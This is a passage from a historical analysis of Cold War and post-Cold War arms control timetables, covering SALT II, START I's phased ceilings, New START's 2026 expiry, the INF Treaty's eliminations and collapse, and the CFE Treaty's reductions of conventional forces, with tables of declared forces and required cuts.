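The ceiling on MIRVs, which also covered bombers fitted with cruise missiles, was higher than either side's existing force. The totals, including the few bombers already fitted, were 1,049 for the United States and 752 for the Soviet Union. Both could therefore add hundreds, the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Soviet Union could also keep its 308 heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have. The treaty met the test Jackson had written into law, but he and other critics now complained about throw-weight. Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator, had warned of a "one-sided instability" if Soviet missiles could destroy American silos but American missiles could not destroy Soviet ones.

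The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both governments said they would keep to its limits. In 1986 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment and announced that the United States would base its force plans on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure" (treaty history held by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

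### START I's three phases

The first START treaty, signed on 31 July 1991, combined equal ceilings with a timetable. The ceilings are from the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, and the forces each side declared in September 1990 are from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The months run from the treaty's entry into force.

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Ceiling at 36 months | 60 months | 84 months |
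|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| All counted warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |
| Heavy missiles | 0 | 308 | none | none | 154 |

Each side had to remove at least the difference between each ceiling and the level before it. Warheads on missiles count toward the total above them.

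| Minimum removals | To month 36 | To month 60 | To month 84 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles: United States | 146 | 200 | 300 | 646 |
| Delivery vehicles: Soviet Union | 400 | 200 | 300 | 900 |
| All warheads: United States | 1,413 | 1,200 | 1,950 | 4,563 |
| All warheads: Soviet Union | 1,121 | 1,200 | 1,950 | 4,271 |
| Missile warheads: United States | 160 | 1,300 | 1,850 | 3,310 |
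| Missile warheads: Soviet Union | 1,366 | 1,300 | 1,850 | 4,516 |

The schedule evened out the two sides' forces in the first three years, when the Soviet Union had to give up 400 delivery vehicles and the United States 146. The Soviet Union also had to give up more than eight times as many missile warheads as the United States. After that, the two sides would make equal cuts if both stayed at the ceilings.

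For the Soviet Union, the limit on missile warheads mattered more than the overall limit. Once it had cut its missile warheads to 4,900, its existing bombers would have brought its total to only 5,755. The United States had so many weapons on bombers that, after the same cut, it would still have been 1,253 warheads over the overall limit. Each side therefore had to give up about 44 percent of its counted warheads, although they started with very different forces.

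START required the Soviet Union to halve its heavy missiles, the SS-18s, which carried ten warheads each. The treaty set no interim ceiling for them, so Moscow could have left all 154 removals to the seventh year. However, it promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 launchers a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991). The United States had no heavy missiles and so made no matching cut.

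START I's ceilings fell due at 36, 60 and 84 months, whether or not anyone had certified the previous phase. The Soviet Union had wanted a fixed schedule like this in 1955, but the West had refused.

The Soviet position on inspection had changed since 1961, when Zorin refused any check on retained weapons. The two sides exchanged data before signing, and the treaty provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, starting with checks of the declared figures. Inspectors could look at a missile still in service to confirm that it carried no more warheads than declared. By 1991 the Soviet Union had already accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of shorter-range missiles.

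The treaty also tried to slow breakout. A state could meet part of its target by removing up to 1,250 warheads from missiles it kept, but it could put the warheads back later. The treaty therefore required a state that removed more than two warheads from a land-based missile to destroy the platform that held them and install a smaller one.

Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union dissolved and left strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four joined the treaty, but it did not enter into force until December 1994, so the final deadline became December 2001. Russia and the United States both met it. In July 2001, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia had 1,198 delivery vehicles and 5,858 warheads, already under both final limits, though it still had 166 SS-18s. The United States had 1,299 delivery vehicles but 7,013 warheads, and it had five months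 left to remove about a thousand of those warheads.

This is the best record of any schedule since 1961 for long-range nuclear weapons, but the circumstances were unusual. Russia was poor and its missiles were aging, so it would probably have retired many of them anyway. The two states also no longer regarded each other as they had in 1982. The record is therefore of limited help in predicting how the same timetable would work between rivals that are both building up.

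### The argument over stability

The preamble to START I states that the parties' interests "require the strengthening of strategic stability". The American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the classic version of this idea in 1961. A nuclear balance is stable if neither side would gain much by striking first, even in a crisis. Arms control should therefore protect weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, and limit accurate missiles and defenses that would help an attacker.

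*Negotiating Primacy* argues that Washington kept using the word "stability" but changed what it meant. American officials described the Soviet SS-18 as uniquely dangerous because it was accurate, carried many warheads and sat in a vulnerable silo. They called their own Trident II and cruise missiles stabilizing because these weapons could survive an attack, and played down how well they could destroy Soviet silos. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

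The results favored the United States on most of the points in dispute:

- The Soviet Union wanted new limits on missile defense as a condition of any treaty. It dropped the condition in 1989 and got none.
- It wanted to ban long-range cruise missiles launched from aircraft. The treaty allowed them and counted ten for each of the first 150 American bombers that carried them, although a bomber could hold twenty.
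- It wanted to ban long-range cruise missiles at sea. The parties only declared their plans for the nuclear ones, up to 880 each, outside the main limits and without verification.
- The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, and here it gave way. The treaty allowed 1,100 warheads on them, but it restricted where they could be based.

Because of the counting rules, each side could deploy more warheads than the ceiling of 6,000 suggested. For example, a bomber armed only with gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. A Soviet analysis projected that the United States would be able to deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials put the figures at about 9,500 and 7,000.

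Private American remarks are the strongest evidence for this reading. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Officials noted that one proposed limit on land-based warheads "would sharply constrain the Soviets, with little effect on the US". Their objection to mobile missiles is even harder to reconcile with Schelling and Halperin. Officials admitted that such missiles were more likely to survive an attack, which should have counted in the missiles' favor, but objected that the United States could not target them.

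Most historians have judged the treaty more favorably, and Krepon ranks START I among the high points of arms control. There was a good argument for cutting the SS-18 first. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker can use 616 warheads to destroy 308 silos and eliminate 3,080 Soviet warheads. A government with so many warheads at risk in so few places has a reason to fire early in a crisis. Submarines at sea do not create this incentive. *Negotiating Primacy* concedes that the missile was a legitimate target for cuts, but objects that the treaty singled it out while leaving the American weapons that threatened it almost unrestricted.

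Some Soviet officials agreed with the Americans about the silos. Experts in the foreign ministry thought the force was too vulnerable and wanted to move towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, which the treaty allowed. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, did not believe small advantages mattered as long as both countries could retaliate. In 1987 he told the Politburo that if they started counting ("they have a rifle, we have a rifle"), they could forget about building socialism. He also needed to cut military spending and later hoped for Western aid.

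The treaty halved the SS-18s, but the number of SS-18 warheads per American silo fell only from about three to 2.7, because the United States cut its land-based missiles too. In 1990 the SS-18s had 3,080 warheads for 1,000 American silos. The treaty limit of 1,540 would have left 1.5 per silo if the United States had kept all its silos, but by July 2001 it was down to 577 land-based missiles. American security depended much more on the warheads at sea.

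The documents leave little doubt that the United States and the Soviet Union each chose a definition of stability that suited its own forces. It is less clear that the American definition persuaded the Soviet Union to make the larger concessions. Gorbachev knew that his were larger and complained that the American ones were "just sunflower seeds", but his economy was collapsing and he had decided that an agreement was worth more than the weapons. He might have accepted much the same treaty even if the American theory had been weaker.

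### After New START

Later treaties had simpler timetables. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned all heavy missiles and all land-based missiles with MIRVs while allowing MIRVs on submarines, but it never took effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no stages. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012 and relied on START I for verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* explains that the United States wanted to be able to reduce at its own pace and put warheads back if conditions changed.

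New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, restored a full inspection system but kept a single deadline. Each side had seven years to reduce to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and both did so by February 2018. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

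New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but the United States declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed a successor. Those six months ended in August without a successor. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

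President Trump has continued to press for a three-way treaty. China resists it because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement sets no ceiling or date, and no treaty now limits American or Russian strategic weapons.

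Adding China to a treaty would reopen the choice between a freeze and equal ceilings. Independent analysts estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, most of them in storage. A freeze would keep it in a distant third place while it is still expanding its arsenal. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. A ceiling of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up over 60 percent of the warheads New START allowed them to deploy, without requiring any cuts from China.

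## The INF Treaty: unequal eliminations in two phases

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the 846 the United States destroyed.

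Most of the gap in numbers was in shorter-range missiles, but the dispute began over the SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union began deploying in the late 1970s. It had a range of about 5,000 kilometers and three warheads that could hit separate targets anywhere in Western Europe, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The Soviet Union also had older single-warhead missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, while the United States had nothing comparable in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, and meanwhile to offer talks on limiting such weapons.

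### From zero to equal ceilings and back

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of working missiles in exchange for a promise not to deploy new American ones. It refused, and it also wanted to count British and French missiles on the Western side.

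In March 1983, Reagan proposed an interim step in which both sides would keep some missiles, with an equal limit on their warheads worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected this too, and its delegation walked out of the talks that November when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

Talks resumed in 1985, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia under that ceiling, and the United States 100 single-warhead missiles at home. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban that also covered missiles with ranges down to 500 kilometers. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling of 100, because any missile found is a violation.

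West Germany had its own shorter-range Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the warheads. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover these missiles, but the United States insisted on an agreement between the two powers alone. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute by promising to destroy the German missiles unilaterally. Soviet allies in Eastern Europe also had missiles of the banned types, which stayed outside the treaty because it was bilateral.

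The final terms resembled Reagan's offer of 1981, but by November 1987 the United States had deployed 429 of the missiles in Western Europe, so it had something to give up. It is hard to tell how much the deployments mattered compared with the change of Soviet leader, since Gorbachev's predecessors had left the talks in response to the first ones.

### The timetable

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. "Shorter-range" means 500 to 1,000 kilometers, and "intermediate-range" means above 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometers. The main dates below come from the treaty text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987).

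| Time after entry into force | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | No more production or flight tests of the banned missiles |
| 30 days | Each side updates its baseline declaration; inspectors begin to check it |
| 90 days | Deployed shorter-range missiles, and all their launchers, are at elimination sites; baseline inspections end |
| 6 months | Missile types that a side had tested but never deployed are gone |
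| 18 months | All shorter-range missiles are gone |
| 29 months | Intermediate-range missiles are under common ceilings |
| 36 months | All intermediate-range missiles are gone |

The treaty therefore began with a freeze. Its later deadlines were fixed, as START I's would be, with no conditions to meet before each one applied. A government that suspected cheating could raise the matter in a joint commission or withdraw on six months' notice.

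Before signing, the two governments exchanged figures for the missiles they held on 1 November 1987. The United States declared 859 and the Soviet Union 1,836. In 1988 they updated these figures to 846 and 1,846. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams carried out 129 baseline inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Richter reports that the inspections generally confirmed the declarations.

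These inspectors counted missiles still in service, which Zorin had refused to allow in 1961. But they could visit only the sites on an agreed list. Satellites and spies would have had to find any missile hidden elsewhere.

The Soviet Union destroyed its first missile, an SS-20, on 22 July 1988, during the baseline inspections. The United States destroyed its first on 8 September. By then the order hardly mattered, because both governments had already admitted inspectors and committed to the same final date.

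The steps were far from equal for shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had 957 to destroy, while the United States had 169 old Pershing IAs, none of them deployed, and one launcher. The 90-day rule took the Soviet missiles out of service long before they were destroyed. Missiles also had to be kept at least 1,000 kilometers from their launchers, which would have slowed any attempt at breakout. The United States had destroyed its last Pershing IA by July 1989, and the Soviet Union had destroyed its last shorter-range missile by late October, about a month before the deadline.

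### Why the ceilings counted warheads

At 29 months, each side's intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads, with at most 180 on deployed missiles. The treaty also limited how many warheads each side's launchers could carry at one time: 171 for deployed launchers and 200 for all launchers.

In November 1987 the Soviet Union had a much larger lead in deployed intermediate-range warheads than in missiles. It had 470 missiles deployed and the United States had 429, but most of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s with three warheads each, while every American missile had one.

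Counting launchers would have caused a different problem. An SS-20 launcher held one missile with three warheads, but an American cruise missile launcher held four missiles with one warhead each. Under an equal limit of 57 launchers, the Soviet Union could have kept 171 warheads on SS-20s, while the United States could have kept anywhere from 57 to 228, depending on its mix of Pershings and cruise missiles. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, explains the limit of 171 warheads as a way to give the two sides equal numbers of warheads in the final months.

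The treaty counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads listed for its type, regardless of how many it actually carried, so nobody had to look inside a missile to apply these limits.

Under a further rule, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a side's intermediate-range force by month 29 than they had in November 1987. All the Soviet missiles covered by this rule were ballistic, so it restricted only the United States, where the share was 36 percent (247 Pershing IIs out of 689 missiles). The United States could therefore keep at most 71 Pershings at that point. Without the rule, it could have scrapped its slow cruise missiles first and kept up to 200 Pershings, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

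### The balance at each date

Harahan lists how many missiles each side destroyed in each year of the treaty. The following balance in intermediate-range missiles comes from subtracting those numbers from the declared totals and counting three warheads for each SS-20 and one for every other missile. The row for November 1990 shows the treaty's ceilings instead of actual holdings.

| Date | American missiles and warheads | Soviet missiles | Soviet warheads | Soviet lead in warheads | Ratio of warheads |
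|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | 677 | 889 | 2,197 | 1,520 | 3.2 to 1 |
| June 1989 | 513 | 467 | 1,391 | 878 | 2.7 to 1 |
| June 1990 | 351 | 200 | 600 | 249 | 1.7 to 1 |
| November 1990 | 200 at most | 66 at most | 200 at most | none at the ceilings | 1 to 1 at the ceilings |
| June 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | none left |

The Soviet figures for June 1989 may be too low by up to 149, because Harahan's table lists every SS-4 as destroyed by then, but his text dates the destruction of the last one to May 1990.

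This was levelling out in practice, although the comparison depends a good deal on whether one counts missiles or warheads. In June 1990 the United States had 351 missiles to the Soviet Union's 200, but the Soviet Union still had 249 more warheads.

Richter describes the principle as "reciprocity of results" instead of reciprocity at every step, and thinks it preserved the military balance throughout. That is only loosely true, because the American position improved at every date in the table, by both ratio and gap. Over the whole treaty, including the shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union gave up missiles that counted for 3,154 warheads and the United States gave up 846. A strict reading of the no-advantage principle would have ruled this out, unless one regards the original Soviet lead as the unfair advantage.

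Geography also affected how much each missile mattered. American missiles in Europe could strike the Soviet Union, but an SS-20 could not reach most of the United States. A Soviet planner could reasonably value the removal of one Pershing II more than the loss of several SS-20s, which is why unequal cuts can leave both sides better off. The risk during the reductions was also small. In 1990 each side still had more than 10,000 warheads on its strategic forces, so a temporary lead in shorter-range weapons would not have let either disarm the other. The order of reductions would matter more to states giving up their last means of deterrence.

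### Destroying the missiles

The elimination protocol, reproduced by the Reagan Library (1987), was meant to prevent anyone from restoring a missile. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages and crushed the front sections. They cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise and severed the wings and tail. They had to cut launching equipment at places other than assembly joints, because parts separated at a joint could be bolted back together. The rules for some vehicles were milder. Crews cut only 78 centimeters off an SS-20 launcher's chassis, behind the rear axle, which left a usable truck.

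Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by firing them during the first six months. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s, and the United States fired none. The protocol banned collecting flight data from these launches, except for safety, so that they could not serve as tests.

Each part of the schedule had its own kind of inspection:

- Elimination inspections covered the destruction itself. A side could not destroy a missile unless the other side's team was there to watch, and both then signed a record. American teams made 129 of these visits to the Soviet Union.
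- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base had shut. Missiles had to leave in complete units, such as a Pershing battery or an SS-20 regiment, so a side could not thin out all its units and keep every base running.
- Short-notice inspections checked current and former bases. Each side had 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors named the site only after they had landed, and the host then had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving.
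- Resident inspectors watched the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar-looking stage, so American inspectors could measure what came out. Soviet inspectors watched a former Pershing motor plant in Utah.

By May 1991, American inspectors had made more than 400 visits and Soviet inspectors more than 230. The United States destroyed its last Pershing II on 6 May, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s six days later.

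The treaty required both sides to destroy missiles but not nuclear explosives. Before sending a missile to the elimination site, a side could remove and keep its warhead device and guidance parts. The United States later rebuilt Pershing II warheads as bombs. In 1947 delegates had argued over whether dismantling a bomb counted as destroying it, and the INF negotiators avoided the question by requiring the destruction of missiles instead.

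How easily the eliminations could be reversed depended on which part would take longest to replace. A government that wanted to rebuild the force would still have had the warheads, but it would have needed new missiles, launchers, bases and trained crews. That would probably have taken years, and inspectors were watching for many of the signs. But the treaty did very little to reduce the total supply of nuclear explosives, which a schedule for abolishing nuclear weapons would have to include.

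### A completed schedule and a lapsed ban

By 1 June 1991 both sides had destroyed every missile they had declared, completing the schedule. The ban was supposed to last indefinitely, but that depended on both governments continuing to want it. The right to inspect ended after thirteen years, in 2001.

In March 2005 the Russian defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal from the treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. American intelligence later concluded that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, at around the same time.

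The treaty allowed long-range tests of a ground-launched cruise missile from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia allegedly exploited this exception by first testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked permissible on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out this account, which the director of national intelligence made public in 2018.

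The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, which Russia denied. After Washington named the missile in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its range was less than 480 kilometers. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

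A longer inspection period might not have prevented this. The short-notice visits covered listed sites, and the resident inspectors were watching for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. President Trump also gave as a reason to leave that the treaty never bound China, which had built many missiles of this range. The 1987 schedule worked well for eliminating the missiles that existed at the time, but it could not ensure that the two governments would still want the ban thirty years later.

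After the treaty ended, Vladimir Putin announced a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned types in any region until American ones appeared there. Liang (2025) recounts in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the United States and its allies rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In their view, the freeze would have started from a false baseline. In October 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and at the American missile-defense sites in Romania and Poland. Early in 2022 Washington was willing to discuss limits, but it broke off the talks when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

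Russia dropped the moratorium on 4 August 2025. The Foreign Ministry said the conditions for observing it no longer existed, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The ministry cited exercises in the Philippines and Australia with Typhon, an American ground launcher that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. By then, Russia had used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine and started serial production. Belarus expected to host the missile in 2026.

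In September 2026 the ministry's spokeswoman warned that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic weapons (Sputnik, *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites*, 2026). Two months later European diplomats told the Financial Times that they were ready to discuss limits on missile deployments with Russia (Meduza, *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia*, 2026). Limits on deployment alone would be weaker than the INF Treaty, which banned production from its first day.

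## The CFE Treaty: conventional forces cut to parity between blocs

The INF Treaty removed one class of missile from Europe but did not limit the armies there. The Soviet Union and its allies in the Warsaw Pact had more soldiers and tanks on the continent than NATO. From 1973 to 1989, the two alliances failed to agree on how to reduce these forces. In November 1990, they signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set equal ceilings for both.

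### Fifteen years of talks in Vienna

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered forces in the two Germanys, Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Low Countries. Both alliances attended mainly for reasons other than cutting their armies. According to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981), the Nixon administration wanted an argument against senators who were pressing it to bring troops home from West Germany. The Soviet Union attended in exchange for Western attendance at a separate conference on European security.

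In November the West offered to withdraw 29,000 American soldiers, who would leave their equipment behind, if the Soviet Union withdrew a tank army of 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks. In a second phase, each alliance would cut its ground troops to about 700,000.

That July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had doubted that the Soviet Union would accept such a trade. He told his staff that it was unreasonable to expect "a whole tank army" in return for so few Americans, according to the American diplomatic papers in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*. The first phase would have cut soldiers proportionally, though. By Western estimates, the United States had 193,000 ground troops in the area and the Soviet Union had 460,000, and each would have withdrawn about 15 percent. The offer was lopsided because of the tanks and the equal ceiling that would follow.

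The Warsaw Pact proposed that each alliance first withdraw 20,000 troops with their equipment. Every country would then freeze its forces and later cut them by 15 percent. By Western estimates, the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000, a gap of 148,000. After both rounds of cuts, the gap would still have been about 126,000, and the ratio would have been slightly worse for NATO than at the start.

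The Pact replied that the two sides were already equal, so equal cuts would be fair. It also wanted a limit for each country, because under a collective ceiling West Germany could have enlarged its army whenever Britain or Belgium reduced theirs.

In June 1976 the Pact declared 805,000 ground troops in the area, over 150,000 fewer than the Western estimate. Two years later it accepted the common ceiling of 700,000, provided that the West accepted its troop count. The Pact would have had to remove 105,000 soldiers by its own count and more than 250,000 by the Western estimate, so agreeing on a ceiling without an agreed baseline did little to settle the size of its cuts.

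Western figures were also uncertain. In July 1973 the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet troops in the area from 390,000 to 460,000. Under one option Washington was considering, this nearly doubled the required Soviet cut, from 83,000 to 153,000.

In 1984 NATO offered to postpone the argument over data until after the first withdrawals if the Pact accepted Western terms for verification. By December 1985 NATO was asking for the withdrawal of only 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers in the first phase, according to the *CFE Chronology* of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The talks closed in February 1989 without an agreement. Christoph Bluth, who studied newly opened archives, found that the Pact had been trying to keep its advantages while restraining West Germany, so a better method of counting might not have helped much.

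### Equal ceilings for two alliances

The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops on its own, along with 10,000 tanks in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. The next month the Warsaw Pact published new figures for its forces, including 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*.

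New talks opened in March 1989, this time on equipment from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. NATO proposed a limit of 20,000 tanks for each alliance, and the Warsaw Pact accepted it in May. The final treaty set equal ceilings in five categories of equipment. The holdings below are those the 22 signatories declared in November 1990, as given in FAS's *Reduction Years*.

| | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO holdings | NATO must remove | Warsaw Pact holdings | Warsaw Pact must remove |
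|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12,914 | | 34,665 |

NATO's figures include the equipment of East Germany, which had joined West Germany six weeks before the treaty was signed. Most of what NATO had to remove was therefore former Warsaw Pact equipment. NATO members also set their own limits slightly below the treaty's, so they had to remove 5,949 tanks instead of 5,091. NATO was 861 aircraft below the treaty's ceiling.

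The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* required every state to announce a maximum for its own holdings, because an alliance cannot be held to a limit unless some member is responsible for each tank. Allies agreed on these maximums beforehand so that the total fitted under their group's ceiling. A state could later raise its maximum if the total stayed within the ceiling, and otherwise only if an ally lowered its own. The Warsaw Pact's foreign ministers signed a formal agreement on their shares on 3 November 1990, while NATO settled its shares informally.

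No state could have more than about a third of the equipment in the area, which was about two-thirds of its alliance's share. The limit for tanks was 13,300. The Soviet Union took 13,150, which left 6,850 for its five allies.

The treaty also divided the area into zones to stop either side from massing its forces near the center of Europe. A separate limit covered the northern and southern edges, known as the flanks, so that neither side could move its tanks there instead. The article on the flanks opens with a promise that no state's security will suffer "at any stage". That promise is closer to McCloy's security test of June 1961 than to the no-advantage principle.

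### A percentage of the excess

States made their reductions over 40 months. During the first 120 days, inspectors checked the declared holdings, and each state could destroy equipment at no more than two sites at once. A state had to remove 25 percent of its excess in each category by month 16, at least 60 percent by month 28, and all of it by month 40. The treaty fixed these dates, as the INF Treaty had.

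The excess is the difference between what a state declared and its maximum. If a state holds *H* tanks and may keep *L*, then after removing a share *p* of its excess it holds *H* − *p*(*H* − *L*). Applied to each alliance's tanks, the schedule gives these results:

| | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 33,191 | 25,091 | 8,100 | 1.32 to 1 |
| Month 16 (25%) | 29,893 | 23,603 | 6,290 | 1.27 to 1 |
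| Month 28 (60%) | 25,276 | 21,521 | 3,755 | 1.17 to 1 |
| Month 40 (100%) | 20,000 | 19,142 | 858 | 1.04 to 1 |

In every phase the Pact had to remove about 2.2 tanks for each one NATO removed, because its excess was 2.2 times as large. Each phase therefore narrowed the gap and brought the ratio closer to 1 to 1. If both sides had instead cut by the same proportion until the Pact reached 20,000 tanks, NATO would have had about 15,100 and the ratio would have stayed at 1.32 to 1.

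Under strict levelling out, the Pact would have had to remove 8,100 tanks before NATO removed any. Here both sides started together.

The treaty set equal limits for the two alliances, but individual states could still have unequal forces. According to figures revised in 1991, the Soviet Union had to cut its tanks from 21,658 to 13,150, and the United States had to cut its tanks in Europe from 5,904 to 4,006. The Soviet Union would still have had more than three tanks for every American one in Europe.

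A weakness of the method was that it rewarded a state for shrinking its baseline. Suppose a state has 30,000 tanks, may keep 20,000, and moves 1,000 out of the area before the count. It then has to destroy 9,000 tanks instead of 10,000. If the treaty had required it to cut its holdings by a third, moving the same 1,000 would have reduced the number it had to destroy by only about 333.

The drafters closed part of this loophole by basing the excess on holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater. A state therefore gained nothing by moving equipment between those dates, but the drafters could not prevent moves before signature.

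### Tanks beyond the Urals

Before November 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The entire Warsaw Pact then had to remove only 34,665 pieces. Some governments called the move circumvention and worried that the equipment could quickly come back.

Western officials also suspected that the Soviet Union had under-reported its remaining weapons by as many as 40,000. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum, printed with a speech by the chief American negotiator, Woolsey, in *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, reports that the difference shrank to under 3,000 within three months, once American intelligence had traced the transfers. The declaration was roughly accurate, and the Soviet Union had reduced the baseline by moving equipment rather than lying about it.

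The second dispute was about equipment that stayed in Europe. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to its navy for coastal defense, and argued that the treaty did not cover them because the negotiators had agreed to leave out naval forces. Together with the existing naval infantry, these units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 guns. The other 21 signatories replied that tanks on land counted regardless of which service owned them. The United States refused to ratify the treaty until the matter was settled.

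On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made two pledges:

- It would limit the disputed naval units to their existing equipment and remove the same number of weapons from its forces elsewhere. This was legally binding, and it raised the Soviet excess in tanks from 7,575 to 8,508. About half of the weapons to be destroyed could be destroyed east of the Urals.
- It would destroy at least 14,500 of the pieces it had already moved east, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. This was only a political commitment. NATO could watch by satellite but had no right to inspect.

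The Soviet Union still described the naval cuts as obligations outside the treaty, while the others maintained that the treaty had required them all along. This arrangement satisfied the US Senate, which approved the treaty in November by 90 votes to 4.

### One alliance disappears

By then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. Its military structure dissolved in the spring of 1991, before any state had begun the required reductions, and the Soviet Union broke up that December.

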